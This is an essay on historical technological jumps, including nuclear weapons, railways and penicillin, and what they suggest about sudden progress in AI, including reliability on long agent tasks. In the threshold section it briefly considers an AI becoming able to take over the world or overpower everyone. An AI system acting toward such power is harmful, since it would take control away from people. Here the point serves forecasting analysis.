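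AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates a jump of about 7,000 years. Other ways of extending the past trend still give more than 3,000 years, whereas the *Great Eastern*'s jump nearly vanishes with a different curve. If anything, the figures slightly understate the improvement, because they include the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the explosive filling of ordinary bombs.

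The cost of an explosion is a different matter. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates these costs for the energy of one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more atomic bomb, with the factories already built | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |

The evidence for this is weak. The estimate for the cost of one more atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive in an ordinary bomb, not its other parts. Still, there's no sign that nuclear weapons suddenly made explosive power cheaper.

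These figures also measure energy rather than destruction. One huge explosion wastes much of its energy on whatever is closest, which it destroys many times over. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 bombers with 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the damage at Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT. For Nagasaki, the estimate was 125 bombers with 1,200 tons. If each atomic bomb cost $25 million, or about $335 million in 2014 dollars, then in 2014 dollars it cost about $160,000 per ton of ordinary bombs replaced at Hiroshima and $280,000 at Nagasaki, many times the price of TNT. Including the cost of the bombers and crews needed to drop the ordinary bombs would narrow the gap, perhaps by a lot.

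The US military had nonetheless embraced nuclear weapons as a bargain by 1950. According to a Brookings Institution study cited by AI Impacts, nobody ever validated this assumption. Nuclear explosions did eventually become much cheaper. A 2013 US plan implies a cost of roughly $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, though some of the weapons it covers may be refurbished.

Nuclear weapons brought a jump in power per kilogram but not in cost. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this is because people care more about cost, so they search harder for ways to reduce it and find many small ones. This explanation is plausible, and it would be reassuring if it held in general, but nuclear weapons are only one case. Their rough cost parity with TNT in 1945 could easily be a coincidence, since nothing in physics requires a new source of energy to start at about the same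 price as the old one.

### Why the bomb arrived so suddenly

Grace lists four possible reasons. The bomb used a new physical phenomenon, nuclear fission. The Manhattan Project, which built it, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. Scientists realised very late that such a weapon was possible. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could start with a tiny bomb and gradually improve it.

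The jump probably came mostly from the new physics. A nuclear reaction releases vastly more energy per kilogram than a chemical one, and AI Impacts points out that this difference alone seems to account for the jump, whether or not the reaction has a threshold. The critical mass helps explain why no weak nuclear bombs came first, but even a weak one would have been far more powerful per kilogram than TNT.

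A few years before the bomb, even physicists generally didn't think it was possible. Once governments took the idea seriously, it seemed worth a noticeable share of national income. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* argues that if people had known for decades that a bomb was possible but very expensive, they could have saved up and built one as soon as it was worth the money. Instead, the United States started almost as soon as it learned that a bomb was feasible, which suggests that bombs had already been worth building for some time. On this account, the massive budget was mostly a consequence of discovering so late that a bomb was possible, rather than a separate cause.

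### What the bomb changed in 1945

On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American bombers dropped nearly 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo. They burned about 16 square miles of the city and killed around 100,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed less than five square miles. It killed perhaps 70,000 people at once and may have killed 140,000 by the end of the year. Destroying a city in a single night was therefore possible before the atomic bomb, and American bombers had already burned more than sixty Japanese cities by the time it was used.

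The difference was that a single aircraft could now do it. The Tokyo raid destroyed about one square mile for every 100 tons of bombs. The Hiroshima bomb weighed just under five tons and destroyed nearly one square mile per ton. That was about a hundredfold improvement, far less than the 2,000-fold improvement in energy. The two gains look similar when measured in years of earlier progress, because chemical explosives had improved so slowly that even a hundredfold gain would have been worth about 4,000 years.

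Historians still disagree about how much the atomic bomb contributed to ending the war, because the Soviet Union attacked Japan within days of the first bombing. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria early the next day, a few hours before the United States bombed Nagasaki. That night the emperor decided to accept the Allied terms, provided that he kept his throne.

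Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), thinks the bomb played the larger part in Japan's surrender. Sadao Asada likewise argued that it gave the politicians who wanted peace a way to surrender without blaming the army. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), thinks the Soviet attack mattered more, because Japan's leaders had hoped Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. Those leaders had already watched dozens of cities burn without surrendering, which supports his view. The emperor's statements are inconclusive. Of the two events, his broadcast to the nation on 15 August mentioned only "a cruel new bomb", and his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned only the Soviet attack.

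Even if the bomb was decisive, it may have shortened the war by only a few months. The Strategic Bombing Survey claimed that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the bomb, the Soviet attack or an invasion. Later historians have found that the Survey's own interviews with Japanese officials don't support such confidence. Even a few more months of war would have been terrible for people in China, Southeast Asia and Japan.

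### Four years without a rival

From 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe, supporting a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockading West Berlin, even though those years should have been the best chance a jump ever gave one country to dominate all others.

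One reason is that the Americans had very few bombs. According to AI Impacts, the United States had built nine by the end of its 1946 tests and exploded five, which left four. It had about fifty in 1948, and crews had to assemble each one before use. During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

Fifty atomic bombs were also less overwhelming than they sound. By the Survey's estimates for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they would have done as much damage as 60,000 to 105,000 tons of ordinary bombs. The Allies dropped about 2.7 million tons on Europe during the Second World War, and Germany fought on until their armies had overrun most of it. Fifty atomic bombs in a week would have been more of a shock than the same destruction spread over years. But the Soviet army might still have occupied much of Western Europe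 in response, and American leaders had little desire to start another world war.

The American lead was also short. Soviet spies had worked inside the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb would work, had been public since Hiroshima. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so it overestimated the remaining lead by about four years.

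A jump worth 7,000 years of progress thus gave the United States a four-year lead. The size of a jump depends on how slowly the technology had been improving, while the length of a lead depends on how quickly rivals can copy the technology. The length of the lead is the important number for anyone worried about one party gaining a decisive advantage.

A jump could still bring dominance. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union had still had none, or if American leaders had been more ruthless, the monopoly might have ended very differently. The case suggests that a new weapon takes time to turn into power, and that a lead has to last at least that long to bring dominance.

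Most of the effects of nuclear weapons came after the American monopoly ended, when both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. Some people credit these weapons with preventing a third world war, and others think the world was lucky. These effects depended on how powerful the weapons had become, and would probably have been similar if explosives had taken fifty years to reach the same power, with several countries keeping pace. Because of the jump, only one country had the bomb in August 1945, and nobody had prepared for it. That was important, but it's only part of what people mean when they call nuclear weapons the jump that changed the world.

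### How well size predicted effect

Three of the ten events had clearly large or measurable effects within twenty years: the second telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. All three are among the five biggest jumps, which suggests that bigger jumps are more likely to have such effects. But even if size were irrelevant, there would be a one in twelve chance of all three being in the top half. The result also depends on judgments about which events were consequential. If the 1919 flight counts too, the chance of at least three of the four being in the top half rises to about one in four.

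Among the five biggest jumps, size doesn't predict how much each one changed the world. The pyramid ranks first, the useless first cable ranks above the useful second one, and the missile ranks last even though it put every major city within half an hour of destruction. Whether people had a pressing use for the invention and could keep using it seems to matter more. Merchants badly wanted faster news and the second cable kept delivering it, while hardly anyone needed a ship for 4,000 passengers.

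Ten events are too few to show much more than this, and some of them are connected. The *Great Eastern* laid the second cable, and the missile mattered mainly because it could carry a nuclear warhead. The suggestions that AI Impacts collected also probably favoured inventions that were already well known. More importantly, the list includes only large jumps, so we can't compare them with other inventions. Seven of the ten may have changed little within twenty years, but most ordinary inventions also change little. A fairer test would start with the inventions that mattered most and count how many of them arrived in a jump.

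## Did the most consequential technologies arrive in jumps?

Most of the consequential technologies did not arrive in jumps, as far as anyone can measure. AI Impacts looked for jumps from the printing press, penicillin and Eli Whitney's cotton gin, all widely seen as world-changing, and found no robust ones. Grace concluded that inventions with a reputation for importance often brought continuous progress, though importance and discontinuity aren't wholly unrelated, since nuclear weapons were both important and a big jump.

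The three inventions failed the test for different reasons, some of which have more to do with the surviving records than with the inventions.

### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg developed his press around 1439. The best measure of its effect is probably the number of pages a worker could produce in an hour. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* found no early data on that, so it used the number of books produced in Western Europe and the price of books in England.

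Book production in 1500 was 180 years ahead of its trend. However, the medieval data have only one point per century, and they also show a 161-year jump in 900, when Europe had no printing presses. Historians estimated the medieval figures from surviving manuscripts, with many corrections. They found that the numbers of universities and monasteries and the growth of towns explained almost 60 percent of the variation in output per person. The old trend therefore probably reflects the growth of universities, monasteries and towns more than any progress in copying.

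English book prices also fell, but they had already fallen with the arrival of paper, so this later fall is hard to call a jump. The evidence from before 1450 is 32 price quotes for manuscripts of varying size and quality.

AI Impacts found no robust jump in printing, but that is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. By one estimate, the press cut the labour cost of a book by a factor of about 340. If somebody had recorded pages per worker throughout the Middle Ages, the records would very likely show a large jump when the press arrived.

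### Penicillin

The records for penicillin are much better. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) looks at syphilis because it was one of the drug's main uses, and reports that the biggest departure from trend in American syphilis deaths equaled only five years of progress. That departure came in about 1940, two years before the United States had enough domestically made penicillin to treat ten people. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may explain some of the early decline. Reported cases fell by about 80 percent over fifteen years, but no single year's drop equaled more than four years of earlier progress.

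Penicillin appears to have cured more syphilis patients mainly because more of them could finish treatment. The previous treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90 percent of patients who completed it, compared with 80 to 85 percent for an early course of penicillin. But the older treatment took about a year and could poison the patient, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish. On these rough figures, the share of all patients cured rose from under a quarter to about four-fifths.

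Penicillin was a huge improvement in treating syphilis, but so was the first arsenic drug, which doctors called a "magic bullet". The arsenic drug replaced mercury, the usual treatment until 1910, which could take years, killed many patients and may not have worked. AI Impacts guesses that penicillin was not a large jump compared with the rapid progress just before it.

This conclusion is reasonable for syphilis, but penicillin also cured pneumonia, blood poisoning and infected wounds. A measure that covered all of these might give a different answer. It would also need to account for the sulfa drugs of the 1930s, which had already made some of these infections less deadly.

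### Whitney's cotton gin

Eli Whitney built his cotton gin in 1793. A common account holds that it contributed greatly to cotton's later dominance of American exports and to the growth of slavery. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* puts the gin 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day. That is a moderate jump, but the estimate isn't robust because most of the data are second-hand or third-hand claims about unspecified machines.

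American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's gin appeared in 1793, and it continued on much the same path afterwards. Most plantations had one within five years, but some planters kept their foot-powered gins until the 1860s, partly because Whitney's machine damaged the fibre. Angela Lakwete, a historian of the gin, also thinks its history was one of continuity.

But the gin may still have been important, even though production grew steadily. Short-staple cotton, the only kind that grew inland, was hard to clean before Whitney's machine. Without it, production might have levelled off once planters ran out of suitable land near the coast. An invention can matter enormously without producing a jump if it arrives in time to keep an existing trend going.

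### Steam power

Economic historians have mostly studied how much famous technologies raised output rather than whether the technologies' performance jumped, but their work also shows how quickly the effects on output came.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting, which divides the growth in output per worker among its sources. For steam engines in British industry, he added two parts:

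contribution = (engines' share of national income × growth in steam horsepower per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of GDP

Between 1870 and 1910, for example, income from steam engines was about 2.2 percent of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell, from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use by the end of the period, this saved about £38 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds another 0.05 points a year. Crafts used a similar method for railways.

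| Period | Engines in industry | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, so steam had its greatest effect 80 to 100 years later. Even then, it supplied only about a third of the growth in British output per worker, which Crafts' broader figures imply was a little over 1 percent a year in the mid-19th century. Over the whole 150 years, the contributions in the table add up to a rise of about 23 percent in output per worker.

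Steam took so long partly because the early engines wasted fuel. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took the older Newcomen engine 30 pounds, but waterwheels were still cheaper for many purposes. In 1830 steam provided only as much power as water did, and engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. A technology that small can't do much for the whole economy, however quickly it improves. High-pressure engines eventually needed only 5 pounds of coal for the same work, but they weren't economic in textile mills until the 1840s, when manufacturers had better boilers.

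Growth accounting doesn't measure how much poorer Britain would have been without steam. The figures overstate that loss in one respect, because people would have invested some of the money in waterwheels or other equipment instead. But they also leave out indirect benefits, such as factories becoming more efficient when they clustered in cities, so they could be too low overall. Crafts thinks these benefits were larger after 1850, so including them would strengthen the case that steam's main effects came late.

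### American railways

Robert Fogel tried to answer the harder question for American railways in 1964. He estimated how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by water and road, allowing for extra canals that Americans might have built instead. Economists call this extra cost the social saving, and Tim Leunig gives the formula as:

social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity bought at the new price

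If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

Fogel's estimate for railroads was surprisingly small, given that many people thought they had made the modern American economy. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg 2024) reports his estimate as 2.7 percent of the economy, while the Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux* reports it as 5 percent at most. Either figure equals roughly a year of American growth at the time.

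The formula seems to exaggerate the benefit, because people would have shipped less if transport had cost more. But it also assumes that the rest of the economy works efficiently. Paul David objected in 1969 that cheap transport could let factories grow and become more productive as they grew. The social saving leaves out this kind of gain.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate a related effect. American manufacturers in their data spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. They could therefore have created value by producing more, but constraints such as high markups or difficulty borrowing held them back. Railways helped them expand by connecting them to more customers and suppliers. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that losing this expansion would have cost another 5.5 percent, about tripling Fogel's total.

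That calculation holds the American population fixed. If fewer people would have moved to the country without railways, the loss rises to 27 percent. But many of those people would have worked elsewhere, so the higher figure reflects the size of the American economy more than the railways' benefit to the average person.

Donaldson and Hornbeck, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 64 percent, and that feasible new waterways would have prevented only 13 percent of that loss. Yet the full loss comes to only about 3.2 percent of the economy.

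Estimates of an invention's effect can thus depend on the researcher's assumptions as much as estimates of a jump's size do. A tenfold range in the estimates for one technology in one year is a good reason to distrust any precise ranking of inventions by importance. In every estimate, though, the benefits in 1890 came from a network that had taken about sixty years to build.

### Electric factories

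Electricity's effects took about forty years to arrive, counting from the first commercial power stations in the early 1880s to the productivity boom of the 1920s. Paul David gave the standard explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which is that factories were slow to switch to electric motors and even slower to reorganise around them.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. Manufacturers packed the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors, and had to keep the whole system turning even when only a few machines were in use. The first factories to adopt electricity often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved relatively little.

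The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order they were used, build cheaper single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the others. But a firm with a serviceable old factory had little reason to tear it down, so the change depended on new buildings and on engineers who knew how to design them. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half by 1920. David estimated that their spread could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

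The exact share is uncertain because David estimated it from several decades of growth statistics, and other things were also changing in the 1920s. The delay itself is much clearer. A sudden improvement in motors in 1900 would probably have shortened it only a little, because motors were no longer the main obstacle.

### Big ideas and small improvements

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguished macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, which improve or adapt existing techniques. Macroinventions are rare and abrupt, and Mokyr thought the far more common microinventions accounted for most gains in productivity.

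Steam power depended on both a radical idea and a long series of improvements. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 was radical because it turned heat into useful work on a commercial scale. But it used 30 pounds of coal for work that the best engines of the early twentieth century did with 2. Watt, the boiler makers and many less famous engineers made that fifteenfold improvement over about two hundred years.

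In Mokyr's account, neither kind of invention achieves much alone. Most macroinventions would have remained curiosities if nobody had made them cheaper and more reliable, and microinventions run into diminishing returns. Engineers could have improved waterwheels indefinitely without freeing factories from rivers. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much of the benefit came from Newcomen's idea and how much from later improvements, just as one can't divide a rectangle's area between its length and its width.

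Mokyr's term "macroinvention" refers to the novelty of an idea, whereas a jump is defined by performance on a metric, so an invention can be one without being the other. The *Great Eastern* was a large jump made mostly from existing ideas. Newcomen's engine was a new idea, but it was so inefficient that it was worth using mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. A macroinvention can also have little economic effect, as the hot-air balloon did.

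The distinction is hard to test because historians decide which ideas were radical after learning what became of them. It is still a good explanation of why a technology can begin abruptly but have most of its effects gradually.

### Why first versions are poor

Korzekwa similarly found that the first versions of the technologies he studied for AI Impacts were nearly always bad. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient.

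His explanation is that the first people to achieve something usually concentrate on the one thing needed to succeed. The builders had to extend a First World War bomber's range to fly it across the Atlantic, but they could sacrifice everything else that made it useful as a bomber. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, because the Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little nuclear material to spare for experiments.

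The size of a jump is a poor guide to its effects partly because a nearly useless first version can set the record, as with the two transatlantic cables. The better version that people use may then appear as a smaller jump or none at all.

Korzekwa's second pattern is that progress often speeds up after a major advance. The speed of crossing the Atlantic took about 300 years to double under sail and about 50 under steam, and then doubled twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. A standard measure of telecommunications, capacity multiplied by distance, doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. A new technology has many obvious flaws, and people learn how to fix them once they can build and use it. But computer hardware kept to much the same trend through several changes in the underlying technology.

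He also noticed that major advances, such as penicillin, tend to follow a period of rapid but less famous progress, and that experts often disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Disagreement over how signals travel through very long cables contributed to the failure of the first transatlantic telegraph, and few researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work.

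Korzekwa didn't check these patterns rigorously, and he estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. His examples also came largely from technologies that people had suggested as possible jumps, so the sample overrepresents inventions with a clear first version and may be less informative about technologies that emerge without one.

### A jump as the start of faster progress

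Grace found a more direct link between jumps and later progress. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 15 had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She infers that anyone who sees a jump should expect a much higher chance of further fast progress.

If she is right, the new rate can easily matter more than the jump. Book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. The jump in 1500, equal to 180 years of progress at the old rate, raised output to roughly three times what the old trend predicted. Over the next three centuries, the faster rate multiplied output by about 126, when the old rate would have multiplied it by about 7. By 1800 the faster rate had therefore raised output by a factor of about 17 relative to the old rate, compared with a factor of about three from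 the jump. The data are poor, but the general point doesn't depend on them, because a faster rate keeps compounding after a one-time jump.

Light sources are a more extreme case. Light intensity had been growing by about half a percent a year until 1943, when flash lamps developed during the Manhattan Project produced a large but not robust jump. Over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90 percent a year, mostly because of lasers, which work on a different principle. Nearly all the progress came after the jump, so a forecaster who studied only the jump would have missed it.

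Grace calls the link a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it, and it has at least two problems. One is that AI Impacts' method can create the link by itself, since the start of an acceleration can show up as a jump. Such a jump gives no advance warning of faster progress because it is already part of it.

The other problem is that she counted trends, while a forecaster usually sees a single jump and wants to know what comes next. Of the 20 trends with jumps, 14 (70 percent) had a jump that coincided with a change of pace. But those 20 trends contained 88 jumps, and her figures show only that at least 14 of them (16 percent) came with a change of pace. Even 16 percent would be far above the chance of a sharp change in an ordinary year, so the observation is worth taking seriously.

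Nor does faster progress always last. The burst of record heights that began with the Pyramid of Djoser was over within about a century.

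## How can steady progress have sudden effects?

Steady progress has sudden effects when it crosses a threshold, a level of performance that a technology must reach to be of much use for some purpose. An aeroplane with a range of 1,500 miles is as useless for a non-stop flight across 1,600 miles of ocean as one with a range of 15 miles. Two of AI Impacts' ten large robust jumps, the 1919 flight across the Atlantic and the 1957 intercontinental missile, happened this way.

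### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liner averaged in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a jump. But the first aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, so liners kept the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing for another sixteen years, while aeroplanes became faster and flew further.

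In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, or 122 miles an hour, around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had taken sixteen years to become that much faster than the Wrights' machine, but the record for crossing the ocean included none of this progress until they had enough range, and then it included all of it at once:

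crossing record = speed of the fastest ship, or of the fastest aeroplane with enough range, whichever is higher

The jump was so big partly because aeroplanes' range had improved slowly. If they had been able to cross a few years earlier, they would have been slower when they first took the record, and the jump would have been smaller.

The flight had little immediate effect on travel, because aeroplanes still had to become safe, comfortable and affordable. Steamship companies did not begin to abandon their transatlantic services until the 1950s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. AirlineRatings' *How The Jet Airliner Eclipsed Ocean Liners* reports that jets affected passenger shipping almost immediately after entering service. Yet AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in crossing speed between 1945 and 1973,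 and the large jump in speed had come almost forty years before the sudden effect on liners.

### A missile that had to be fast

A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to start fast enough to coast to its target. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest range is:

range = speed² / g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. A range of 1,600 miles requires a launch speed of about 5,000 metres per second, which at the best launch angle moves the missile forwards at about 7,000 knots. The fastest earlier craft that could have carried a weapon across the Atlantic was an airliner of 1945, which flew at 288 knots. Any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean would therefore be more than twenty times as fast as the previous record.

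The Soviet R-7 was the first missile to fly that far, in August 1957. It cut the shortest time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. The R-7's exact speed is uncertain, but this hardly affects the result. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* points out that its horizontal speed would have had to be under 2,314 knots for it to be less than a century ahead of the trend. At that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres of its launch site.

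The trend in rockets gave plenty of warning of this jump, though the speed of Atlantic crossings alone gave none. The German V-2 of 1944 already reached about 3,000 knots, although it could travel only about 200 miles. Range grows with the square of speed, so a rocket needed to be just under three times as fast to travel eight times as far. Grace concludes that a forecaster could have predicted the jump by noticing that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes.

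Some people foresaw the long-range missile. In 1943 Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, predicted a powerful weapon that would arrive too fast for anyone to hear, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the timing of even a foreseeable jump can be hard to predict. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told senators in 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket would be impossible for many years. The warning was still useful, because the United States began flight tests of its own missile in the same year as the Soviet Union. This 500-year jump gave the Soviet Union a much smaller lead than the atomic bomb had given the United States.

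### Paying for a threshold in advance

One argument for expecting sudden effects from AI is that its value could jump even if its abilities improve smoothly. Boats, for example, might improve gradually for centuries until one can reach the next island. Similarly, AI might pass a level at which it becomes far more profitable, or able to take over the world.

AI Impacts replies that people will spend more to reach a valuable threshold, which offsets much of the gain. Suppose that guns shoot bullets at 100 metres per second, and that a gun that could shoot them at 500 would be a hundred times as useful. If ordinary guns are worth $10, the faster gun is worth $1,000, so manufacturers will make it as soon as it costs them slightly less than that. The first buyers will then pay nearly a hundred times as much for a gun, so the jump in speed barely changes the value they get for their money.

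AI Impacts acknowledges that this is a theoretical argument with little evidence. Its main example is the atomic bomb, which had no clear cost advantage over TNT. The example fits the argument poorly because hardly anyone spent money on a bomb until a few years before it existed. The reply also implies that valuable thresholds should produce jumps in technical metrics, as with the speed of guns. If such jumps are rare, then either thresholds this valuable are rare or people seldom manage to cross them in a single jump.

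The reply works only if people know about the threshold. If nobody realises that faster bullets are so useful, a manufacturer might stumble on the better gun when it costs only $50 to make. Its value exceeds its cost by $950 from the first day. Something like this probably happened with nuclear weapons, and it could happen with AI, whose developers often discover what a system can do only after they have trained it.

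Even a known threshold can be too expensive to cross gradually. For example, a transatlantic cable carries no messages until it is finished. Suppose crossing a threshold is worth $100 billion, but nobody can raise more than $5 billion for it. Everyone has to wait until the cost falls to $5 billion, and whoever crosses then gains twenty times what they spent. This is more likely with software, because a developer pays for the research once and can then make copies very cheaply.

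A more serious problem is that one person's gain may be another's loss. A man who spends $990 on a gun worth $1,000 to him gains only $10, but anyone he shoots with it loses far more. AI Impacts' reply judges progress by value for money, which is the wrong measure for anyone worried that a rival or an AI system could become able to overpower everyone else. Such a project could cost so much that it was a poor investment and still be just as dangerous.

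None of this shows that AI has such a threshold. The most natural candidate is human ability, since work could shift quickly from people to machines once the machines are slightly better. AI Impacts doubts that this would be sudden, because people differ in skill and AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks. Machines can also help people before they replace them, as navigation software helped drivers long before cars could drive themselves. But this isn't always possible. A human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that drives dangerously, just as ships in 1910 couldn't use the speed of aeroplanes.

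### Why small gains in reliability matter for long tasks

Long tasks are a plausible source of thresholds in AI because one mistake can ruin all the earlier work. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Half of all runs survive this many steps:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps that half of runs survive | Chance of completing 500 steps |
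|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 95% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes success on a 500-step task go from very unlikely to more likely than not. This is because the number of steps a system can complete before it is likely to fail depends on its error rate, which has fallen by a factor of ten.

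The change can still be gradual, however. To go from a 10 percent to a 90 percent chance of completing a task of any length, a system has to cut its error rate by a factor of about 22. This requires about four and a half halvings, which take about two and a half years if the error rate halves every seven months, or a year and a half if it halves every four months. Either is fast for an industry that has to reorganise itself, but anyone who keeps testing the systems would have advance warning.

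Some jobs require AI to succeed much more than half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that if a system has a constant failure rate, the tasks it can complete 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete half the time. For 99 percent reliability, the tasks are about a seventieth as long. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months, AI would take about four years to go from 50 to 99 percent reliability on a given task. A company that needs 99 percent may find AI useless for most of that time, even though it is improving steadily.

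### When steps aren't independent

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this arithmetic on language models with a long but very easy task. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. It didn't need to know anything else or make a plan.

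The five largest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A constant success rate of about 95.5 percent per turn would produce this result, but the model started well above that, so the models were becoming less accurate as they went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written themselves. Even when all of these were correct, the models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so the length of the conversation was part of the problem. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. Length alone barely affected much larger models, but they too made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained mistakes.

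Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this weakness and could do far more steps in a single turn. With at least 80 percent accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If the steps were independent, the success rate per step would be about 99.99 percent for GPT-5 and 99.95 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the two models, although GPT-5 could do tasks five times as long.

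Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and parts of the sum can in principle be done in parallel. Any mistake also counted as a failure in the experiment, whereas people and AI systems can often notice and correct their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

Independence is still a fair approximation in many cases. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports on 10,664 runs of AI systems on tasks of varying length. A constant failure rate fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a certain task length, after which their success rate dropped sharply. These are the cases where a slightly better model could suddenly become useful.

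On more realistic tasks, success rates usually fall more gradually with task length than they would if failures at each step were independent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, found that the tasks AI could do with 80 percent reliability were four to six times shorter than those it could do half the time. With a constant failure rate, they would be about three times shorter. Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant rate in early 2026. He concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that systems become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

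But the same data could arise without any system becoming more reliable. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk of failure at each step and half carry a 10 percent risk. The average risk starts at 5.5 percent. After 50 steps, almost all the runs that have not yet failed are on the easier tasks, so their average risk is close to 1 percent, even though no task's risk has changed.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that METR's curves can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, and instead examines whether repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome. It found no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task. For five leading models in an earlier release of METR's data, the risk seemed to rise, though this depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In a later release, the results varied with how METR had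 obtained the human completion times.

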